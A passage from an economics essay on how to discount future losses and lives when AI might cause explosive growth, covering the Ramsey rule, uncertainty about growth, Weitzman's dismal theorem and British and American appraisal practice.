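| 10% | 20 | $36,900 | $1,800 |
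| 15% | 90 | $8,200 | $91 |
| 30% | 8,100 | $91 | 1 cent |

Pure time preference alone reduces the $1 million loss to $741,000. People are 8,100 times richer when the loss occurs, so with η at 1 each dollar matters 1/8,100 as much, which reduces the $741,000 to $91. With η at 2, the analyst divides by 8,100 again.

Climate economists deal with a milder version of this effect. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) estimates a lower cost of carbon emissions when the discount rate follows an optimistic growth scenario than when it reflects the slow growth of recent years.

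Moll and Imas advise people to think about levels of income before growth rates. Someone who spends $40,000 a year today would spend about $180,000 in 30 years at 5 percent growth, $800,000 at 10 percent and $324 million at 30 percent. An analyst who doesn't believe the last figure should not use 30 percent as the average for three decades, and a forecast of explosive growth doesn't require that average. Erdil and Besiroglu define growth as explosive if world output in even one year exceeds 130 percent of its previous peak. One year at 30 percent and 29 years at 2 percent average 2.9 percent, which makes the loss worth $307,000 today with η at 1.

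At rates this high, the method of compounding matters. The table uses continuous compounding. If output instead grows by 30 percent a year, compounded annually, the equivalent continuous rate is 26.2 percent, and the present values become $283 and 11 cents.

Explosive growth also makes the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus mostly about η. At 2 percent growth, the $1 million loss is worth $533,000 under Stern's parameters and $192,000 under Nordhaus's 2007 parameters. At 30 percent growth, Stern's discount rate is 30.1 percent and Nordhaus's is 61.5 percent, and nearly all of that gap comes from η. The loss is then worth $120 under Stern's parameters and about one cent under Nordhaus's.

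Stern's near-zero ρ, the most controversial number in his Review, raises the present value by a factor of only 1.5, while his lower η raises it by a factor of 8,100. Even so, the resulting $120 is about 1/1,600 of what Nordhaus's parameters give under ordinary growth. Giving future people equal weight therefore does almost nothing to keep explosive growth from shrinking the present value of a fixed sum.

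### Losses that grow with the economy

Many losses grow with the economy. A bad law might reduce productivity by 5 percent for as long as it stays in force, and a cyberattack that stops payments for a month does more damage in a larger economy. As Weitzman showed in his review of Stern, the net discount rate on a proportional loss is ρ + (η − 1)g, so growth cancels out when η is 1. In that case, 30 years of 30 percent growth makes the loss 8,100 times larger in dollars, which offsets each dollar mattering 8,100 times less.

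The table shows how much of today's consumption would be worth giving up to avoid losing 5 percent of consumption 30 years from now, again with ρ at 1 percent.

| η | Worth today at 2% growth | Worth today at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 1.25 | 3.2% | 0.39% |
| 1.5 | 2.7% | 0.041% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.0005% |

At ordinary growth rates, the choice between these values of η changes the answer by less than half. At 30 percent growth, moving η from 1 to 1.25, the value Freeman and Groom recommend to the British Treasury, cuts the answer to about a tenth. This is because utility has an upper limit whenever η is above 1, and enormously rich people are already so close to it that losing 5 percent of their consumption barely lowers their wellbeing.

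When η is below 1, the effect reverses. With the parameters of Nordhaus's 2023 model, ρ at 0.1 percent and η at 0.95, the net rate at 30 percent growth is minus 1.4 percent. It would then be worth giving up as much as 7.6 percent of consumption today to avoid a 5 percent loss in 30 years. Raising η from 0.95 to 1.25 would make little difference under ordinary growth, but under explosive growth it makes the same proportional loss count for about a fifteenth as much, even if ρ stays at 0.1 percent.

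Before choosing a rate, an analyst has to ask whether the harm stays the same size or grows with the economy. With η at 1 and growth at 30 percent for 30 years, discounting a proportional loss at the full rate of ρ + ηg, without first letting the loss grow, would understate it 8,100-fold.

### Consumption, averaged up to the date of the loss

Growth forecasts usually refer to GDP or gross world product, but the g in the Ramsey rule is the growth of consumption per person. The two can differ widely while an economy builds the machines that are expected to make it rich. If output rises by 30 percent in a year while the share invested rises from 25 to 42 percent, people consume about as much as they did the year before.

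Models that produce explosive growth do include investment on that scale. In GATE's default run, the optimal initial investment in AI is 24 percent of world output, or about 15 percent when Potlogea and Ho allow for uncertainty and for benefits that investors cannot capture. Actual spending is far smaller. Wachter and Wachter calculate that capital spending by the five largest American AI investors equalled 1.2 percent of American GDP in 2025 and will equal about 2.4 percent in 2026. The share of output that people invest cannot rise forever, so the gap between GDP growth and consumption growth should eventually close, but until it does, a discount rate based on GDP growth will be too high.

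The gap can also last. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines without human help, but people are still needed to make consumer goods. If a 1 percent increase in machines raises the output of consumer goods by a third of a percent, then consumption grows by 10 percent a year when the number of machines grows by 30 percent. With η at 1, the $1 million loss would be worth $36,900 today instead of $91. They regard this as a special case and expect machines that can drive rapid growth to replace labour more generally. But if people were even harder to replace in making consumer goods, consumption could grow slowly while the number of robots and data centres grew rapidly.

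How fast consumption grows also depends on how much people save, and therefore on η. If savers follow the Ramsey rule, their consumption grows at the return on capital minus ρ, all divided by η. With a return of 31 percent a year and ρ at 1 percent, consumption grows by 30 percent a year if η is 1 and by 15 percent if η is 2, but the discount rate is 31 percent in both cases. The tables above hold growth constant while η changes, which suits an analyst who takes a growth forecast from elsewhere and chooses η on ethical grounds. When η also describes how people actually save, a higher η should go with a lower forecast of consumption growth.

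In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), g is the average yearly growth of consumption between now and the date of the loss. Growth after that date is irrelevant because it cannot make people richer when the loss occurs.

If an economy grows by 2 percent a year for 20 years and by 30 percent a year after that, then with ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, a loss of $1 million in year 15 is worth $638,000 today, the same as if growth stayed at 2 percent forever. Using 30 percent from the start would give $9,600. For a loss in year 30, average growth is 11.3 percent and the present value is $24,700, which is 270 times what it would be with 30 percent growth throughout. Gradual acceleration has a similar effect. In one scenario in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), growth rises steadily from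 about 2 percent in 2026 to 18 percent in 2045. The right g for a loss in 2045 is the average over those years, about 10 percent.

### Whose consumption grows

An average can rise quickly while many people gain nothing. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' share of it falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers as a group therefore earn about $20 trillion with or without AI, and the owners of capital get the whole gain. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* acknowledges that some economists who reviewed a draft thought this scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

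Compared with a world without AI, pay also diverges among workers, ending up 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations and 34 percent higher in others. The boom does not make an office worker who owns no shares any richer, so it is no reason to discount a $1,000 loss to that worker in 2030 more heavily.

The present value of a future loss can depend on whether the analyst averages consumption across groups before discounting or discounts each group's loss separately. In one example, two equally large groups consume the same amount today, but over the next 30 years one group's consumption grows by 30 percent a year and the other's by 2 percent. The $1 million loss falls equally on both, in small amounts per person. Average consumption rises about 4,050-fold, and using that average in the Ramsey rule, with ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, gives a present value of $183. Discounting each group's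 half at its own rate gives about $203,000, nearly all of it from the group that stayed relatively poor. The second method is the right one if the aim is to add up effects on wellbeing, because the Ramsey rule is based on the marginal utility of the people who lose the money.

Climate economics provides a modest precedent. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) discounts American damages using forecasts of American rather than global consumption growth. Discounting could likewise use separate growth forecasts for the owners of AI companies and for everyone else, though this requires predicting who will own what and how much governments will redistribute.

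Economic theory is of little help with the wage part of that forecast. Trammell and Korinek find that workers' share of income falls towards zero in most of their models of full automation, but wages can still be high if total income is large enough. Abundant machines can raise wages quickly if people remain even slightly different from machines in what they do well, though wages can fall if firms move equipment away from human workers to build and run robots. For people whose consumption falls without compensation, g is negative.

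### Goods that AI cannot multiply

The discount rate described so far applies to general consumption. If a good becomes more expensive relative to everything else, the analyst must value lost units of it at their future price before discounting. This amounts to subtracting the yearly rise in the good's relative price from the discount rate.

If the supply of a good cannot grow and people keep spending the same share of their budgets on it, its price must rise as fast as total consumption. The net discount rate on a lost unit is then ρ + (η − 1)g, the same as for a proportional loss. After 30 years of 30 percent growth, a service that costs $100 today would cost about $810,000. With ρ at 1 percent and η at 1, the present value of losing one unit in year 30 is $74. Assuming a constant price of $100 would reduce that to about one cent.

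Land in a particular place could well become more expensive relative to other goods, and so could anything people value because a human does it. Trammell and Korinek mention child care, sport, the arts and religious services as work where people might stay in demand, but they say theory cannot predict the relative price of such services. Consumers might prefer a human teacher at almost any price, or they might be content with an AI one, in which case the price of human teaching would rise much less. If such services took up a growing share of people's budgets, as health care has, their prices would rise even faster than consumption, and a future loss could count for more than the same loss today.

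However, scarce goods cannot make up most of people's spending while total consumption grows explosively, because measures of consumption growth weight each good by its share of spending. If most spending went on care, land and live performance, growth would be slow even with unlimited supplies of everything else, and the ordinary discount rates of the past would apply.

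## When explosive growth is only a possibility

Forecasts of growth over the next few decades range from about 2.5 percent to 30 percent a year, and hardly anyone is certain of either figure. With a range this wide, averaging the forecasts and putting the mean into the Ramsey rule to get a single discount rate makes a future loss look far smaller than it is.

### Averaging discount factors instead of growth rates

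Suppose growth has an even chance of being 2 percent or 30 percent a year, with ρ at 1 percent and η at 1. A $1 million loss that is certain to happen in year 30 either way is worth $407,000 today if growth is 2 percent and $91 if it is 30 percent. The average is about $203,000. Putting mean growth of 16 percent into the Ramsey rule instead gives a discount rate of 17 percent and a present value of $6,100.

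The larger figure is correct because people in year 30 will be either 1.8 or 8,100 times as rich as people today, and neither outcome involves 16 percent growth. The loss reduces their wellbeing by some amount in each case, and the expected reduction is the average of the two amounts. Gollier therefore applies the Ramsey rule separately to each possible future and weights the resulting present values by probability. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) likewise argued that analysts should average discount factors rather than discount rates.

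In this example, a single discount rate of 5.3 percent produces the averaged discount factor. Newell, Pizer and Prest call this the certainty-equivalent rate in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*.

The possibility of an explosion can raise that rate only so far. Let p be the probability of explosive growth. The averaged factor is at least (1 − p) times the factor under normal growth, because the explosive case can only add to it. The yearly rate therefore exceeds the normal rate by at most

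−ln(1 − p)/t.

When p is one half, this limit is 2.3 percentage points over 30 years and 0.7 points over a century. The correct rate for a century is 3.7 percent, which gives a $1 million loss 100 years from now a present value of $24,900. Using mean growth would give a rate of 17 percent and a present value of 4 cents.

| Chance of 30% growth | Certainty-equivalent rate over 30 years | Worth today of $1 million lost in year 30 | Worth today if mean growth goes into the rule |
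|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | $407,000 | $407,000 |
| 10% | 3.4% | $366,000 | $176,000 |
| 50% | 5.3% | $203,000 | $6,100 |
| 90% | 10.7% | $40,700 | $212 |
| 99% | 18.3% | $4,200 | $99 |
| 100% | 31.0% | $91 | $91 |

Someone 90 percent confident of explosive growth should still value the loss at nearly 450 times what someone certain of explosive growth would, because almost all of the value comes from the remaining 10 percent chance of normal growth. The explosive growth rate matters little by comparison. Doubling it to 60 percent would lower the value at even odds by less than $50.

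Uncertainty also makes the choice of η matter much less. If 30 percent growth is certain, raising η from 1 to 2 divides the present value by 8,100. If the odds of such growth are even, the same change lowers the value from $203,000 to $112,000, roughly the same proportional drop as under ordinary growth.

### Why the rate falls for more distant losses

With even odds, the certainty-equivalent rate is 16 percent for a loss one year away, 9.3 percent for ten years, 5.3 percent for 30 and 3.7 percent for 100. The explosive case's share of the averaged discount factor shrinks over time, to about 6 percent by year 10 and almost nothing by year 30. Weitzman proved the general result that the rate for the very distant future approaches the lowest rate that has any chance of being correct. He was thinking partly of technological surprises. In one of his scenarios, a "photon-based technology" replaces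 electronics and brings enormous progress, while in another, people a century from now live in crowded, polluted conditions and are disappointed.

Gollier at first reached the opposite conclusion by compounding today's costs forward instead of discounting future losses to the present. Suppose investments earn 3 percent a year in the slow economy and 31 percent in the fast one. After 30 years, a dollar grows to $2.46 in the slow economy or about $10,900 in the fast one. The average is $5,470, equivalent to a return of 28.7 percent a year. At that rate, the $1 million loss is worth only $183 today, compared with $203,000 by Weitzman's method.

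Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the conflict. The $10,900 arrives when people are so rich that an extra dollar hardly matters to them, so an average of unweighted dollars overstates its value. If both calculations weight dollars by marginal utility, they give the same rate, which declines towards the lowest possible rate. Under logarithmic utility, Weitzman's original average is exactly right.

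According to Gollier, this work is the reason the British Treasury's discount rate drops to 3 percent after year 30 and eventually to 1 percent for effects more than 300 years away. *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?* (Arrow, Cropper and colleagues, 2012) reports the views of a panel that advised the US Environmental Protection Agency and included Nordhaus, Weitzman and Gollier. The panel found the theoretical case for declining rates compelling, with two conditions.

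One is that the uncertainty must concern the economy. The panel saw no basis for assigning probabilities to discount rates that differ because experts disagree about what people owe to later generations. The odds in the table above can therefore come from a survey of growth forecasts, but not from a survey of opinions about η.

The other condition is that shocks to growth must persist. In each of Weitzman's scenarios, the rate stays the same forever. Suppose instead that growth is 2 percent now and has a constant chance of about 5 percent a year of jumping permanently to 30 percent. The further away a loss is, the less likely normal growth is to last until then, so the discount rate rises with distance, from 3 percent at the start to 7.3 percent over 30 years and 7.8 percent over a century. It never passes 8 percent, the normal discount rate plus the yearly chance of a jump. Someone who thinks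 explosive growth is bound to come eventually, but has no idea when, should therefore not use a declining schedule. Even so, they should value the $1 million loss in year 30 at about $110,000.

### Why the usual formula for uncertain growth fails here

Textbooks handle uncertain growth by adding a term to the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ημ − ½η²σ²

Here μ is the mean of annual growth and σ is its standard deviation. The formula holds when each year's growth is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The new term is negative because marginal utility rises more when people turn out poorer than expected than it falls when they turn out richer by the same amount. Uncertainty about growth therefore makes a sure future dollar worth more today.

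The adjustment is tiny for ordinary fluctuations in growth. With μ at 2 percent, σ at 3 percent, η at 2 and ρ at zero, Gollier finds that it lowers the rate from 4 percent to 3.82 percent, because good and bad years largely cancel out. They no longer cancel when the long-run mean is uncertain, with standard deviation s, and the adjustment becomes ½η²(σ² + s²t), which grows with the time horizon t. Using 13 experts' forecasts of world growth to 2100, Gollier gets a rate of 2.4 percent for benefits that are certain and 90 years away, compared with 4.2 percent from mean growth alone.

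An even chance of 2 or 30 percent growth has a mean of 16 percent and a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Treating that spread as yearly fluctuation gives a discount rate of 16 percent, as if a new coin toss set growth each year. Treating it as uncertainty about the long-run mean gives a rate of minus 12.4 percent for a 30-year horizon, because a normal distribution this wide includes a one-in-eight chance that consumption shrinks over three decades, even though it grows in both scenarios. The correct rate is 5.3 percent, far from both answers, so an analyst facing a possible growth explosion should list the scenarios and average their discount factors directly.

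### Losses that depend on how fast the economy grows

The loss in these examples happens whether or not growth explodes. Weitzman made the same assumption, treating an investment's payoff as unrelated to the state of the world. But harm from AI may depend on whether growth explodes. The $1 million loss in year 30 is worth about $46 today if it happens only when growth explodes, and about $203,000 if it happens only under normal growth. The two losses are equally likely and equally large in dollars, but the first falls on people so much richer that they would barely notice it.

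Jones (2023) observes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI's benefits and dangers are correlated, since AI powerful enough to raise living standards profoundly is also the most likely to pose an existential risk. Lesser harms could follow the same pattern if only very capable systems can cause them. Multiplying the probability of such a harm by $203,000, the present value of a sure loss, could then overstate the harm's present value enormously.

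However, only an extremely strong correlation would have that effect. Suppose the loss is 10 percent likely if growth explodes and 1 percent likely if it doesn't. Its present value is about $2,040, and less than $5 of that comes from the explosive case. For the two cases to contribute equally, the loss would have to be about 4,400 times as likely under explosive growth. There are good reasons to doubt that it is. Moll and Imas, for example, expect rapid AI progress with growth well below 10 percent, and in that economy AI could do expensive damage to people not much richer than people today.

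Climate economists measure a similar correlation with the climate beta, β, which is the percentage by which the damage from an extra tonne of carbon rises when consumption turns out 1 percent higher. A loss of a fixed sum has a beta of zero, and a loss of a fixed share of consumption has a beta of 1. Fast technical progress raises the climate beta because it increases both consumption and emissions. An unexpectedly sensitive climate lowers it because it increases the damage while making people poorer.

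In *The climate beta*, Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018) ran a version of DICE 50,000 times with ten uncertain inputs to see which effect was stronger. Technical progress had the stronger effect, and the beta was close to 1 for horizons of up to about a century. The main reason, as Gollier later explained, is that DICE and many similar models treat damages as proportional to GDP. The result therefore depends a good deal on how the modellers wrote the damage function, and estimates for AI would have the same weakness.

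A positive beta raises both the discount rate on expected damage and the expected damage itself, as Prest (2023) points out in *Disentangling the Roles of Growth Uncertainty, Discounting, and the Climate Beta*. Analysts often account only for the first effect. If growth is g, the present value of the damage is proportional to e^(−(ρ + (η − β)g)t), so growth drops out when β equals η. Prest finds that for any other beta, uncertainty about growth increases the estimated cost of carbon emissions. Using the higher discount rate with a damage figure from a single central forecast gives an estimate that is much too low.

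With explosive growth the mistake would be enormous. Suppose a person who consumes $40,000 a year would lose 5 percent of consumption in year 30. That loss is about $3,600 under normal growth and $16 million under explosive growth. With η at 1, each loss is worth about $1,480 today, so their average present value is also $1,480. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected loss is $8.1 million, and discounting it to $1,480 requires a rate of 28.7 percent a year. An analyst who applied that rate to the $3,600 loss would value it at 67 cents today instead of $1,480.

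*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* lets the discount rate vary with simulated consumption growth, so the calculation accounts for the link between growth and damage without a separate adjustment. For AI, an analyst could specify each scenario's growth and losses together, discount within the scenario, and only then average the results across scenarios.

### Catastrophes that leave people poorer than today

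AI could also make consumption collapse, for instance by helping someone start a war or an epidemic. Losses would then fall on people poorer than people are today, and the growth term would be negative. If consumption in year 30 is half of today's level, growth averages minus 2.3 percent a year. With η at 2 and ρ at 1 percent, the discount rate is about minus 3.6 percent, and a $1 million loss in that year is worth $2.96 million today. This is because each dollar matters four times as much to people half as rich, and pure time preference reduces the resulting value by about a quarter.

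A small chance of such a collapse can account for most of the average. Suppose the odds are 50 percent for explosive growth, 45 percent for normal growth and 5 percent for consumption falling by half, again with η at 2. A sure $1 million loss in year 30 has a present value of about $249,000, of which $148,000 comes from the collapse. The present value was $112,000 with even odds of normal and explosive growth and no collapse.

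Gollier shows how much depends on whether a benefit arrives in a high-growth or a low-growth future. In his example, growth has a 90 percent chance of being 2.33 percent and a 10 percent chance of being minus 1 percent, and the expected benefit in a century is always $1,000. He sets η at 2 and ρ at zero.

| Benefit if the economy grows | Benefit if it shrinks | Worth today |
|---|---|---|
| $1,100 | $100 | $83 |
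| $1,000 | $1,000 | $747 |
| $500 | $5,500 | $4,068 |

The last project resembles insurance because it pays most when people are poorest. Its present value is about 50 times that of the project that pays most when people are rich. Protection against AI disasters might also resemble insurance if those disasters would impoverish people. Gollier also calculates that a 1 percent annual chance of consumption halving would lower the discount rate on sure benefits from 3.82 percent to 0.71 percent.

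These calculations value small sums that reach people after a collapse, such as emergency food stores. Preventing the collapse itself is too large a change for the Ramsey rule. With η at 2, a fall to half of today's consumption costs as much utility as a rise from today's level to infinite wealth would add. (Extinction leaves nobody to consume anything, so a discount rate for consumption cannot value it at all.)

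### Weitzman's dismal theorem

When η is above 1, utility is bounded above but not below, and marginal utility grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman uses this to derive his "dismal theorem," in which the chance of extreme poverty can outweigh any ordinary discounting.

His model has two dates, the present and a time roughly two centuries later. The value today of one sure unit of later consumption is its expected marginal utility, discounted for pure time preference. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption is normally distributed with a known variance. Then, at very low levels of consumption, probability shrinks faster than marginal utility rises, so the expected marginal utility is finite.

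But people have to estimate the width from limited data, which contain few disasters. When Weitzman allowed for this, the normal distribution became a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails. However many observations people have, the probability of a deeper collapse falls too slowly to offset the rise in marginal utility, so average marginal utility is infinite. Taken literally, this would justify almost any sacrifice today to provide one more certain unit of consumption in the future.

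Weitzman did not take the infinite value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and linked it to something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. With η at 2, valuing survival at 100 times yearly consumption puts the minimum at 1 percent of today's level, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts the minimum at 0.1 percent. He proved that the value of the guaranteed unit grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises.

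The value of a sure future dollar depends heavily on the assumed minimum level of consumption. With η at 2, an extra dollar matters 10,000 times as much to someone living on 1 percent of today's consumption as to someone living at today's level. A 1-in-10,000 chance of falling that far therefore adds $1 to the value of each sure future dollar, before discounting for pure time preference. If the minimum is 0.1 percent, the same chance of falling to it adds $100. Nobody knows which minimum is right, or whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million.

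The theorem applies only when tails are fat, marginal utility rises without limit as consumption falls, and the damage has no known limit. Weitzman thought climate change met these conditions. For illustration, he assumed a 5 percent chance that warming would eventually pass 10°C and a 1 percent chance that it would pass 20°C, but he stressed that these figures were extremely crude.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which exclude a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He objected to the utility function because, if zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could destroy it, however tiny the chance of impact, and no society behaves that way. He also noted that the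 theorem does not identify which policy to adopt, since an infinite expected loss is no reason to spend money on a measure that would not prevent the worst outcomes.

Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history, using changes in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1 percent of ten-year periods. The Pareto parameter, which measures how quickly deeper collapses become rarer, was about 4.2 across all the disasters and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 percent. A lower value means a fatter tail. Taking 3 as a typical value, Nordhaus calculated that the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which is higher than most estimates.

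That margin is narrower than it looks. His estimates describe the chance of a decline of at least a given size, and for a parameter defined that way, the theorem holds once η reaches the parameter's value. The threshold would be 3 in his typical case and about 2.4 for the worst collapses, with a wide margin of error. An η of 2 is still below the threshold, but not by much. The countries in his data could also trade with other countries and receive aid from them, which would not be possible after a global catastrophe.

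Weitzman anticipated part of the reply in his paper. He accepted that an analyst can always remove the infinity by capping the damage or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where the analyst sets the cap or cut-off. Nordhaus thought climate change probably failed to meet the theorem's conditions, but his list of other extreme events that deserve careful attention included earthquakes and "robotic enslavement".

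## Discounting lives rather than money

The growth term shrinks the present value of a future dollar because rich people benefit little from one more dollar. But someone 20 times as rich as people today would lose at least as much wellbeing by dying a year early as people today would, and would pay far more to prevent it. If an analyst values a future death at what people will then pay to avoid it, the growth term cancels out.

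### How growth cancels out

Jones shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* how to put a price on a year of life. If death counts as zero, a year lived at consumption c adds u(c) in wellbeing. Dividing by marginal utility, u′(c), converts that into dollars, so a life-year lost at date t costs u(c_t)/u′(c_t) in the money of that date. Multiplying by the discount factor from the Ramsey rule gives its value today:

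e^(−ρt) · [u′(c_t)/u′(c_0)] · [u(c_t)/u′(c_t)] = e^(−ρt) · u(c_t)/u′(c_0)

The marginal utility of consumption for future people, u′(c_t), cancels because their wealth raises the number of dollars a life-year is worth and lowers the value of each dollar by the same factor. This leaves the wellbeing in the lost year, discounted only for pure time preference. Dividing by u′(c_0) converts the result into today's money.

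The usual utility function assigns zero utility to today's level of consumption, which would make living today no better than being dead. Jones therefore adds a constant, set from evidence on the value of a statistical life (VSL). A VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left implies roughly $250,000 per life-year, or about six times annual American consumption per person ($40,000). With η = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, the utility of consumption c is 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 today and stays below 7 however much consumption grows.

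Now suppose consumption grows by 30 percent a year for 30 years and ρ is 1 percent. Utility in year 30 is almost exactly 7, and pure time preference reduces it to 5.2. A life-year lost in year 30 is therefore worth 5.2 years of today's consumption, or about $207,000. An analyst who kept the price of a life-year at $240,000 and discounted it at the full rate of 61 percent would value the same life-year at a quarter of a cent.

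The table gives the present value of a life-year lost in year 30, measured in today's consumption.

| Growth | η = 1, price rises with wealth | η = 1, price fixed | η = 2, price rises with wealth | η = 2, price fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9 years | 2.4 years | 4.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 10% | 6.7 years | 81 days | 5.1 years | 4 days |
| 30% | 11.1 years | 5 hours | 5.2 years | 2 seconds |

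Even at 2 percent growth, holding the price of a life-year constant understates the loss by half or more. If the price rises with wealth, faster growth makes a future life-year count for more, because richer lives contain more wellbeing. This effect is small when η is 2, since utility is already near its ceiling. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, and a life-year lost after 30 years of explosive growth is then worth almost twice as much as one lost today.

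The same holds for whole lifetimes. If a person has a 1 percent chance of dying each year, and ρ is again 1 percent and η is 2, their expected remaining years of life are worth 325 years of today's consumption with 2 percent growth and 347 with 30 percent growth. If each life-year instead had a fixed price and was discounted at the full rate, the totals would be 100 years with 2 percent growth and less than 10 with 30 percent growth.

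### How fast the value of life rises with income

Government analysts rarely write down a utility function. They start from a VSL in dollars and may raise it as incomes grow. Let ε be the income elasticity of the VSL, the percentage by which it rises when income rises by 1 percent. (Jones and Tonetti's ε, which measured how easily one task can replace another, is a different quantity.) If income grows at the same rate as consumption, the VSL grows at εg while the discount factor shrinks at ρ + ηg, so the net discount rate on lives is

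ρ + (η − ε)g.

If ρ is 1 percent, η is 2, consumption grows 10 percent a year and the VSL today is $10 million, the present value of preventing one death 30 years from now depends heavily on ε.

| ε | Net rate on lives | Worth today of preventing one death in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | $18,400 |
| 1 | 11% | $369,000 |
| 2 | 1% | $7.4 million |

In theory, η and the value of a life-year determine ε. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York explains in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that, under the standard utility function, ε equals η plus one divided by the value of a life-year. If η is 2 and a life-year is worth 6 years of consumption, ε is about 2.17. As people get richer, ε approaches 2 and the growth term cancels.

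Most empirical estimates of the income elasticity of the VSL are much lower. Lashkari puts them at 0.5 to 1, citing two reviews of the evidence by W. Kip Viscusi and co-authors, an OECD report, and a study by Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn. Working backwards through the formula, he infers that η is only 0.3 to 0.8, below nearly every value in the climate debate. But Costa and Kahn's own estimate was 1.5 to 1.7, above his range. They followed American wages for dangerous work from 1940 to 1980, while many of the lower estimates compare people with different incomes at one time. Evidence on change over time is more relevant to discounting, which depends on how the VSL changes when everyone gets richer.

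If the lower estimates are right and η is about 0.5, growth still cancels out and utility has no upper bound. A life-year lost after 30 years of 30 percent growth would then be worth about 136 years of today's consumption.

An analyst runs into trouble by taking ε from wage studies and η from another source, such as a view about inequality. If ε is 1 and η is 2, the growth terms do not cancel, and the analyst discounts lives at ρ + g. After 30 years of 10 percent growth, people are 20 times as rich, and the analyst would count each of their lives as a twentieth of a life today, before any pure time preference. Few people would accept counting a rich person's life as a twentieth of a poor person's when both are alive at the same time. Measuring ε more precisely cannot justify this ratio, because the discrepancy comes from using one attitude to money to set the monetary value of a life and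 a different attitude to weigh that money.

### What government agencies do

American agencies convert deaths to dollars and discount those dollars like any others. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that the Department of Transportation's main value of a statistical life for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, and that figures from the environmental and health agencies were close to $12 million. The Environmental Protection Agency discounts at 2 and 3 percent, while Circular A-4 prescribes 3 and 7 percent.

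Most of the agencies let the VSL rise with income, though by different amounts. The Department of Transportation assumes an ε of 1, while the Environmental Protection Agency has long used 0.4 as its central figure. The resulting VSL growth rates differ by about one percentage point a year at ordinary rates of income growth, but would differ by six points at 10 percent growth.

Britain took the opposite approach until October 2026. HM Treasury told departments to discount effects on health and life at 1.5 percent instead of the standard 3.5 percent, leaving out the 2 percentage points that came from growth. It reasoned, as in the algebra above, that the wellbeing from an extra year of life does not decline as incomes rise. Official guidance for British flood defences, *FCERM grant in aid discount rates price indices and capping*, applied the lower rate to risks to life, mental health, stress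 and the emergency services, and the standard rate to everything else.

In their review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom called the separate health rate "not strictly incorrect" but needlessly complicated. They recommended converting health into money in each future year and then discounting at the ordinary rate. They argued that present values would barely change if the money value of health rose by 2 percent a year. They called growth of about 2 percent an acceptable default but wanted the Treasury to get a proper estimate of the income elasticity.

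The Treasury updated *The Green Book*, its manual for appraising public spending, on 28 October 2026. It cut the main discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent (University of York, 2026). According to *greenbook*, a manual for software that carries out Treasury appraisals (Coverdale, 2026), the new guidance also withdrew the health rate and told officials not to use different rates for different types of proposals.

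The next table shows how much a life-year lost in 30 years counts under each rule, relative to one lost now.

| Discount rate | If the money value of a life-year is fixed | If it rises 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| US, higher rate: 7% | 13% | 24% |
| US, lower rate, and UK since October 2026: 3% | 41% | 75% |
| UK health rate until October 2026: 1.5% | 64% | not applicable |

Under the new British system, an official who forgets to raise the value of health each year understates the present value of a life-year in 30 years' time by almost half. The old rate carried no such risk and, because it did not depend on growth, would have needed no adjustment in a growth explosion.

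The new method works only if the value placed on health rises along with the discount rate. If British growth were expected to reach 10 percent and the Treasury raised its discount rate to match, the rate would be 13 percent before any allowance for risk, with ρ at 0.5 percent and η at 1.25. If the value of health still rose by only 2 percent a year, a life-year lost in 30 years would count for under 5 percent of one lost today. The old rule, which removed growth from the calculation, would put it at 86 percent.

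### Safety as a luxury

Economists call a good a luxury if people spend a larger share of their income on it as they get richer. Safety should be a luxury when ε is above 1, because people's willingness to pay to avoid a given risk then rises faster than their income. Under the standard utility function, ε is above 1 whenever η is 1 or more. With η at 2, a life-year is worth six years of consumption to an average American today, and 13 years of their own higher consumption to someone twice as rich.

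*Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) models economic growth when every new idea has a danger level as well as a benefit. Society can adopt ideas freely and grow fast, or screen out the dangerous ones and grow more slowly. Because the value of life can rise faster than consumption, a society may gradually choose more screening as it gets richer. The best growth rate can be far below the highest feasible one, and in some cases falls to zero.

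An earlier abstract of the paper, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *The revealed preference for health care*, included logarithmic utility among the cases in which safety eventually takes priority. Jones also found that health's share of research spending has grown in the United States and other rich countries. That fits his theory, although ageing populations and public subsidies for medicine could explain part of the trend.

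Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply the same idea to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. In their main model, technology A sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a fraction x of it and give up the rest to reduce danger, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly chance of catastrophe is proportional to

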